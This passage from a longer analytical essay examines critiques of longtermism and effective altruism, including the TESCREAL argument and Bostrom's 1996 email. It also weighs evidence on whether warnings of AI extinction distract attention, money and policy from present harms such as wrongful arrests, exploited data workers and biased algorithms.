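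In the reply that also defended Beckstead's passage, Avital Balwit argued that Torres had quoted Bostrom selectively. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be the first, second, third and fourth priority, but he was describing what followed for standard utilitarians, and Balwit says he isn't one. He also called a catastrophe from which humanity could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next line, which Torres omitted, he suggested that people should perhaps regard both such a catastrophe and extinction as unimaginably bad.

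On priorities, Balwit answered that longtermists ask where the next dollar should go, not how society should spend all its money. At the time, she wrote, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, while the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. She added that most longtermists would be glad to see more spent on climate change too. She said "potential" means first of all the people who could exist. Few longtermists are transhumanists, in her experience, and she said Bostrom and Ord want only to avoid permanently ruling out changes to human nature.

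Balwit is right about the quotations, and right that a longtermist need not be a transhumanist. Bostrom's version of longtermism is harder to separate from transhumanism. His 2013 paper counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as one kind of existential catastrophe. A peaceful and prosperous world that stayed at today's level of technology for a billion years would therefore count as a catastrophe. This gives Torres evidence about longtermism as a doctrine, but only about Bostrom's form of it.

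On harm, she wrote that longtermists seemed unusually careful not to hurt anyone, and mentioned how many of them gave to charity and avoided meat. That answer is less convincing now, because Sam Bankman-Fried did both and was convicted of defrauding FTX's customers.

### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Gebru and Torres extended the argument in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. They wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their answer is a group of overlapping ideologies, whose initials make up the name:

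- **T**ranshumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, and perhaps become something more than human.
- **E**xtropianism: a libertarian branch of transhumanism, organised in the late 1980s, that seeks unlimited growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- **S**ingularitarianism: AI that improves itself will soon bring change too fast for humans to follow.
- **C**osmism: our posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
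- **R**ationalism: here, the community around the website LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning and worries a great deal about AI.
- **E**ffective **A**ltruism and **L**ongtermism, in the senses already given.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that they drew on the writings of leading figures in the race to build AGI, investigative reporting about who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sets out the resulting timeline.

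Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging childbearing among people he considered fit and discouraging it among the rest. California sterilised people it deemed unfit from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, used the name "transhumanism" for the idea that the human species could transcend itself. The Extropy Institute followed in 1988, and its circle included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

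Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. After its 2010 summit, Demis Hassabis secured an investment in DeepMind from the billionaire Peter Thiel, who had also funded Yudkowsky. Another DeepMind founder, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence". Thiel and Elon Musk were among those who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015.

Gebru and Torres distinguish the older, coercive eugenics from a second wave, which began in the 1990s and presents genetic enhancement as an individual choice. They argue that the old prejudices persist in the second wave. As evidence they cite offensive remarks by leading figures, support for Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence, and a widespread preoccupation with IQ. Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system in which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, because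 points began at 120.

The most notorious of the remarks is Bostrom's. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023, repudiating the email but leaving it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Crary considers the apology itself racist. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford University investigation had found the apology sincere and concluded that he was not a racist.

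The email is evidence about Bostrom and perhaps about what people on that mailing list could say without embarrassment. His argument that a billion-year future could hold 10¹⁶ lives makes no reference to race or intelligence, and its merit doesn't depend on who wrote it. Similarly, researchers who measure racial bias in software use statistical methods that Galton and later eugenicists invented, and this doesn't discredit their findings.

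An idea's origins can still suggest where to look for a mistake. If people have inherited a habit of ranking others by intelligence, it may turn up in their theories, and Beckstead's suggestion that saving lives in innovative countries matters more comes uncomfortably close to such a ranking. Beckstead answered his critics in a note he attached to the passage. Crary reports that he denies thinking lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, and that he says public health should generally put worse-off countries first. She objects that he hasn't given up the reasoning behind his suggestion.

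The descent from eugenics is also much clearer for transhumanism than for longtermism. Crary, who is at least as hostile, traces longtermism instead to utilitarianism, Derek Parfit's work on population ethics and an Oxford campaign against global poverty. Bostrom connects the two histories. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research that Torres wrote with SJ Beard, describes the field as forming in the 2000s around a transhumanist or techno-utopian world view. So eugenics may be part of the history of extinction research, but it isn't a premise of the argument for preventing extinction.

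### From the goal to the data workers

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). On DAIR's page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and Torres argue that these inherited attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps companies evade accountability.

The paper links the ideology to the harm in several steps. A company that wants a machine to do anything can't define its job, so engineers don't know what to test it for. The machine also needs more data than anyone can check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. People then have to teach the system what to filter out. Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI for as little as $1.32 an hour, and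 some said the work had left them "mentally scarred". General systems can also drive out better narrow ones. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, though the large companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

These harms are real, and the link between very general systems and unchecked data is convincing, but eugenics does little to explain the harms. A company interested only in profit would also send unpleasant work to places where wages are low. The contractor that employed OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi also employed moderators there for Facebook's social network.

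The paper's remedy is to build systems with a well-defined purpose, which engineers can test. That would help with chatbots, but it doesn't address the best-documented cases of harm. The Dutch risk-scoring algorithm had one narrow job, and so did the face-recognition software in Lipps's case. Neither system came from an attempt to build AGI. The victims needed officials who would listen to them, which a more precise specification would not have provided.

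In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take up the paper's claim that the ideologies it describes promise both utopia and apocalypse. They argue that fear of an AI apocalypse spurs believers to build AGI first, and that the promised utopia, supposedly for all humanity, has no place for Black and marginalised people. The first point fits the founders of OpenAI but not Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, says longtermism can lead people either to criticise AI companies because of existential risk or to see AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future.

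### Is there a bundle?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the TESCREAL label comes from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2023 that the label, like a conspiracy theory, presents a varied set of philosophies as the creed of a Silicon Valley cabal. They wrote that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about the future at all. They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of rich technologists. They made their case again in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. Hughes has a stake in the dispute because he once led the World Transhumanist Association.

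It is unfair to call Gebru and Torres's account a conspiracy theory, since they name people who openly belonged to several of these groups at once. Bostrom, for example, appears under four of the seven headings. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. But readers may still draw the wrong conclusions from the overlap.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan imagines a medieval peasant visiting the United States, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free speech and equality before the law, and might reasonably give their shared outlook a name. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future, although Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. The label "TESCREAL" is useful for describing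 such shared assumptions, but it misleads when someone treats it as a single programme and attributes one member's views to all the others.

Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, and uses climate change to show it. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand. Longtermists value avoiding extinction so highly that this risk would be enough to make them seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They don't campaign for one because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous. This also answers part of Crary's complaint, since a theory that could require grounding every plane wasn't designed to suit its donors, although those donors have never had to decide whether to fund such a campaign.

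### Who decides which risks count

Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) as insiders. Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and both think it vital to study global catastrophes. They object to the field's dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian. It defines existential risk as the loss of a very large amount of value, and relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions about what is valuable. In a version published in 2024, Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't hold these values, though people in the field often speak for humanity as a whole. They also call the approach undemocratic because it fits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

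When they posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, they said they had lost friends and collaborators over it, partly because of disagreements about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. They were describing a climate of fear, which doesn't show that any funder punished them. But if researchers believe that one or two donors can end their careers, those donors influence which criticisms appear even if they never intervene.

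The charge that the field is unrepresentative is easier to check. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists that Forlini cites, about 69% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. The survey covers the whole movement rather than the people who study extinction, but the two groups overlap substantially.

Experts are never representative of the public, and they don't need to be to estimate probabilities, but the size of a loss depends on values. A geologist can estimate how likely a volcano is to erupt, but her training doesn't qualify her to judge whether a billion years without space travel would be a tragedy. Cremer and Kemp propose studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society, and making the field's policy recommendations more democratic. Someone could accept that proposal and still think AI is the greatest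 danger.

Longtermists can also say that elections are biased against future people, who have the most at stake but can't vote. Speaking for them may correct this bias. But future people can't remove a representative who gets their wishes wrong, so those who speak for them are even less accountable than politicians.

More democracy would not necessarily help present victims. The Netherlands has free elections, and its parliament had pressed for tougher action against benefit fraud before the childcare benefits scandal broke. A minority that officials distrust may need courts and lawyers more than a say in research priorities.

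Crary objects more broadly that large foundations decide what counts as good, receive tax exemptions that cost the public a great deal, and answer to almost nobody. She sees longtermism as especially attractive to donors because it treats the economy that enriched them as beyond criticism and casts them as saviours. Chappell answers that while billionaires exist, it is better for them to spend their money on helping others effectively. People can believe that and still campaign to tax them. This is a good defence of accepting the money, but it doesn't settle whether dependence on a few rich donors distorts the movement. Chappell sets that question aside in a footnote as beyond the scope of his paper, though it is the part of the charge that Cremer and Kemp's experience supports.

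Crary's complaint applies to other big foundations too. DAIR itself started with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which are no more answerable to voters than longtermist donors are. The two cases differ partly in scale and partly because neither foundation's fortune came from AI.

Chappell also argues that the political criticism can itself do harm. He estimates that if denouncing effective altruism dissuades one person from giving $50,000 a year to the best health charities, about ten people a year will die as a result. This is a serious argument for funding malaria charities, but a much weaker defense of grants for AI safety, because nobody can count the lives those grants might save.

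### The test of 2026

Some powerful people are hostile to effective altruism, which would be surprising if longtermism served the powerful in general. In mid-September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its head, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and one of his under-secretaries, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous and "pretty dystopian". Forlini connects these attacks with the administration's efforts to prevent AI regulation, which stem from its fears of losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI shares have lifted.

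This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Effective altruists who warn about AI are asking for rules that some of the most powerful people in the world don't want, and those people treat them as opponents. The attacks don't make effective altruists allies of Angela Lipps, but a government that resists regulating AI is unlikely to want rules for police face recognition either.

The powerful disagree among themselves, though, and a government may dislike a doctrine that suits an industry. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about AI that same month while their companies kept building it. Musk is an even clearer example. He called MacAskill's book a close match for his own philosophy, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Three months later he founded the AI company xAI. Longtermism evidently did little to restrain him, which supports the critics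 who think it can make ambition look noble. But because he acted against the letter he had signed, his example is poor evidence that longtermism led him to do so.

Torres (2026) describes a more specific danger in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, arguing that Anthropic is in effect an effective altruist organisation and that selling its shares to the public will bring billions of dollars to the movement's causes. In September Torres thought the listing might be imminent. The "billions" are a forecast, because the amount depends on the share price and on how much the shareholders choose to give away. Not all of the money would go to longtermist projects. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives now. Torres also attacks the movement's extravagance, such as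 the $18.5 million mansion near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought for conferences. That purchase is evidence about the judgment of one charity's leaders, and a longtermist could find it as foolish as Torres does.

The conflict of interest would be a bigger problem than the extravagance, and longtermist arithmetic could make it worse. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of shares in an AI company, and a proposed law would require such companies to pay data workers properly and treat those the work makes ill. If the law lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $100 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, that sum spent on AI safety saves 100 million lives in expectation. Even if the money did only a hundredth as much good, the expected loss would be a million lives, and by that calculation the foundation should lobby against the law.

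There is no evidence that any longtermist funder has reasoned this way, and one who accepted firm limits on harming people might refuse to. But lobbying is legal and less obviously wrong than theft, so the usual limits may not rule it out. An ordinary shareholder who opposed the law would know she was protecting her own money, whereas the foundation's staff could sincerely believe they were protecting future generations, which might make them harder to persuade.

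## Does talk of extinction take attention and money from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. It warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or control. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, including Elon Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

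### The letter and the reply

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models over which Google had pushed Timnit Gebru out. Its authors did not welcome this. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of longtermism, a dangerous ideology that "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". They named the harms they had in mind:

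- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media spread through the world, reproducing old forms of oppression and making information harder to trust.
- Power gathers in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

They wanted a say for the people most affected, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce, and artists whose work companies have taken. They also called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their systems' outputs.

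The reply is a little unfair in accusing the letter of addressing none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked whether machines should be allowed to "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and it called for watermarks on synthetic media and for liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and her co-authors acknowledged the watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But the letter said nothing about data workers or people whom existing systems misjudge, and a pause would not have helped them because it covered only the training of larger models. Police, for example, could have kept using face recognition as before.

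The Future of Life Institute responded the same day in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff wrote that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers were "deeply concerning", and that these and the larger dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". They listed measures against present harms that the institute had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. Their position gets some support from a later example. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This is work for present victims by an organisation best known for warning about extinction, but it doesn't show whether talk of extinction drew other people's time and money away from present harms.

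### Existential to whom?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI might outthink and destroy people. On CNN he said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Fast Company asked Whittaker about the remark. Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised Google employees against a military contract. She found Hinton's remark "stunning". She said that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, and that she heard Hinton as saying, "Those aren't existential to me."

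They were using the word in different senses. Hinton meant a threat to everyone's survival, while Whittaker meant a harm that can wreck a person's life, as six months in jail nearly wrecked Angela Lipps's life. If Hinton is right about the danger, his comparison is hard to fault. Even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Whittaker rejected the premise because she saw no evidence that large machine-learning models had a "spark of consciousness". But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since a system could be dangerous without it.

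Much of Whittaker's complaint was about Hinton's conduct. She said he had not shown solidarity when Gebru and others at Google took risks to stop harm that was already happening. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. Someone who fully shared Hinton's fears could still agree with these criticisms. But Whittaker also claimed that his warnings were "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all from the few corporations that control the technology.

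*Nature*, probably the most influential scientific journal, made the same argument in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, attacked the editorial a year later in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). He quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". He thinks the editors overlooked a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.

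Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. He suggests that society should accept no more risk from a technology that might kill everyone than it accepts from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. To justify dismissing the danger from AI, *Nature* would have needed to be extremely sure that the worried scientists were wrong, and it had no comparable expertise to support that view.

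This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but it doesn't address the editorial's causal claim. Whether a warning is justified doesn't determine whether it diverts attention or money from present victims.

### What would have to be true

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of human extinction from AI draws concern, money or regulation away from AI's present harms. For the talk to hurt someone like Lipps, it has to use up something scarce, such as a newspaper's front page, a foundation's budget or a legislative committee's time. It also has to displace attention to AI's present harms rather than to another subject, such as tax reform, and the lost attention has to be attention that would have done some good.

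A grant can be spent only once, but public attention is less fixed. A reader who becomes alarmed about superintelligence may go on to read about wrongful arrests, which she would otherwise have ignored. Both subjects could therefore gain attention at the expense of topics unrelated to AI.

The word "distraction" also implies a judgment about the risk. Suppose a parliament moves ten hours of debate from biased software to loss of control over AI. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% may say that it has corrected a mistake, while someone who thinks the chance is zero will say that it has wasted ten hours. They can still agree about how many hours moved, so it is worth asking separately how much attention has shifted, even though people's answers tend to follow their views about the risk.

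Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, listed wrongful arrests first among the dangers that regulation should address. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies protect themselves by pointing to enormous future dangers, which makes present ones look small and suggests that only the makers can control their creations. Tobacco companies, by contrast, used to protect themselves by saying that the evidence of harm was too weak. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of extinction and praised American AI companies' voluntary rules in a September 2023 speech, and later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

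Kayser-Bril is right that official language changed, but he infers the cause from the order of events. The pause letter is also an odd example of an industry trick, since its signatories asked governments to halt the industry's most valuable work. Executives were a small share of the signatories, and the institute that published the letter supported the AI Act.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break what they call the Distraction Argument into steps. As they reconstruct it, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and draws legislators' attention to AI systems that don't exist yet, and these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and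 whether it would take anything from present victims.

They acknowledge that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They go too far in saying there is no evidence that the fear contributed to the investment, because OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of concern about catastrophe. On executives, they answer that business leaders have dominated policy in many industries, usually by playing risks down. On legislators, they cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who in 2024 signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophes from the largest models, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

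The paper concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, but allows that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing racist material from a company's training data helps people now but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a defence of his own employer against the charge. Readers can check its reasoning for themselves, but its claim that attention to present harms has held up or even grown depends on evidence from elsewhere.

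### What headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

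In each study, one group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. The participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

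People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. The extinction headlines made them think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The distraction hypothesis would predict that the same headlines also lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The published estimates of that effect are as follows.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
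|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

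A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so one would expect three or four P values below 0.05 by chance alone.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything the extinction headlines made people more worried about immediate harms. The exception is the second study's rating of impact, which fell by 0.42 points, a drop that misses the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. Hoes and Gilardi report this drop and describe the overall effects on immediate harms as mixed, which is more cautious than their title.

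The third study did not reproduce the fall, which is a good reason to doubt that the effect is real. But it wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement, whereas the second study asked each person to rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind. People who have to rate both extinction and biased decisions may take more care to give each enough weight. The fall is a single borderline result, so it gives critics only weak support, though it would be wrong to say that the experiments found none.

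In the third study, people gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for the impact they would have if they occurred. Hardly anyone who thought it over would say that the end of humanity matters about as much as a biased hiring system. Perhaps people rated each risk relative to other problems of its kind. Whatever the reason, the scale can't measure the comparison that longtermists and their critics are arguing about.

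Participants can also give every harm a ten, so they don't have to choose between harms the way an editor chooses stories for the front page. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the outcomes and invited them to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

The comparison with a control group that read nothing doesn't test another way distraction could work. In ordinary life, an article about extinction may appear instead of one about a woman the police jailed by mistake. Its readers may remain just as concerned about the wrongful arrests they already know of, but they never hear about the new one. Testing this would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, over months rather than minutes.

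The experiment resembles the work of legislators and funders even less. Its participants were paid volunteers who read five headlines and moved a slider, whereas a senator's staff hear from lobbyists every week and have room for only a few bills a year, and a foundation's board has a fixed sum to give away. Hoes herself described the finding modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

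### A message that does not sell

Talk of extinction can't take much public attention from other harms if the public gives it little attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This format forced people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

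Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also examined online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the British government's AI summit, and a much-publicised statement on extinction by AI scientists and executives. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed a chatbot.

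These results count against the idea that the public is preoccupied with extinction. They don't show that talk of extinction does no harm to other causes, because a story can fill the news for a week without moving anyone to sign a petition. They are also only partly good news for AI ethics. Inequality, the theme closest to its concerns, did poorly too, and people may care about a teenager's death without caring about a biased algorithm.

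Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to win strong rules against catastrophe. If safety campaigners take this advice, they will bring more attention to some present victims. Critics might still object that a campaigner who talks about Adam Raine because his story raises support for controls on superintelligence is using him, which isn't the same as caring about what his family is owed. She may also drop the subject once a different story works better.

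### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues take most of their real-world evidence from Erich Grunewald, who examined the distraction claim in late 2023. He complained that people on both sides asserted or denied it without checking whether it was true. He works in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the camp that worries about extinction.

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to test whether interest in existential risk lowered interest in 14 other topics, including several present harms and the best-known people and organisations working on them. His model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topics. He found no effect distinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender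 and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. It was associated with fewer searches for "copyright" and very slightly fewer for "AI ethics".

The two topics that clearly gained were critics, and the two that clearly lost were subjects. This might be because journalists covered the quarrel more than the harms, but with 14 topics it could easily be chance. Grunewald also admits that the model is weak. If a group of artists sues an AI company in a week when nobody is writing about extinction, searches for copyright will rise, and the model may wrongly attribute the rise to the lack of extinction coverage. In the raw figures, searches for copyright, AI ethics and algorithmic bias all rose after the spring of 2023, when the fear of extinction reached the headlines.

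He also found that prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the alarm as before it. Whittaker and Bender were among those whose follower counts jumped. This suggests that the public argument about extinction gave its opponents a larger audience. It is weaker evidence about attention to the Kenyan data workers they were speaking for, who have no comparable accounts to measure.

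Funding is better evidence, and the early signs were against the hypothesis that talk of extinction takes money from present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the alarm about extinction, it gave another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms and related causes, but did not say by when. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education and democracy.

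Foundations decide on grants months in advance, so the August 2023 grants may reflect what their boards thought before the pause letter. Talk of extinction could also have slowed the growth of budgets for work on present harms without stopping it. But if such talk had made present harms unfashionable among donors, one would not expect half a billion dollars in funding for that work two years later.

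Much of AI safety's money, like the grants from the FTX Future Fund, came from donors who had moved towards AI from other causes in effective altruism. If they had never heard that AI might cause human extinction, they would more likely have paid for pandemic research or bednets than for a campaign against face recognition. In that case, the people who lose out are children at risk of malaria rather than the present victims of AI.

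Critics could look for their strongest case in how researchers spend their time, because a computer scientist who spends five years studying how to control superintelligence does not spend those years studying false matches. Grunewald has no figures on this. Students choose their fields partly by where the jobs are, and wealthy donors have created many jobs in AI safety.

### What governments did

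The executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction pushes present harms out of policy. It came when alarm about extinction was at its height, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that hypothetical harms could draw away "legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Grunewald relied on the order as evidence, as did Swoboda and colleagues.

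President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to his later report to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that the order had both required developers to share information about the safety of their models and included protections for workers and consumers, and that opponents had said it stifled innovation. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled it along with many other Biden orders, begins by attacking diversity policy, open borders and "climate extremism".

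People who disliked both the protections against catastrophe and those against present harms ended them together, so talk of extinction doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from present harms here. But the loss of these protections removes the best example of a government giving lasting protection to present victims while it worried about catastrophe.

The closest thing to a confirmed case is in Britain. Its AI Safety Institute grew out of the alarm of 2023, and on 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Ten days later a minister told parliament that some dangers might come "from the models themselves" rather than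 from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's mission therefore still included loss of control but no longer included bias.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that an expert at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the agency's change of focus. A critic could reasonably say that "Stochastic Parrots" had predicted this.

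The change has other explanations, though. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interprets it as a turn towards defence and national security, at a time when large AI companies were taking on military work. AI Now criticises the industry and would have had good reason to blame extinction talk if it had seen a connection. The government announced the change at a security conference and presented it partly as a way to economic growth.

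The institute did not abandon present victims altogether. It set up a team to study crimes that have identifiable victims now, such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The wrongdoers in these cases are criminals, whereas in the Dutch benefits scandal and in wrongful arrests the wrongdoer is largely the state, which a security agency is unlikely to investigate.

It is also unclear how much changed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they are right, the decision that mattered came in 2023. At the British summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers and the other concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better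 placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible, but it helps present victims only if somebody does deal with those problems.

The American counterpart went further. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its list of tasks includes neither bias nor loss of control over AI. If fear of extinction were the reason bias was dropped, it would be odd for loss of control to be missing too.

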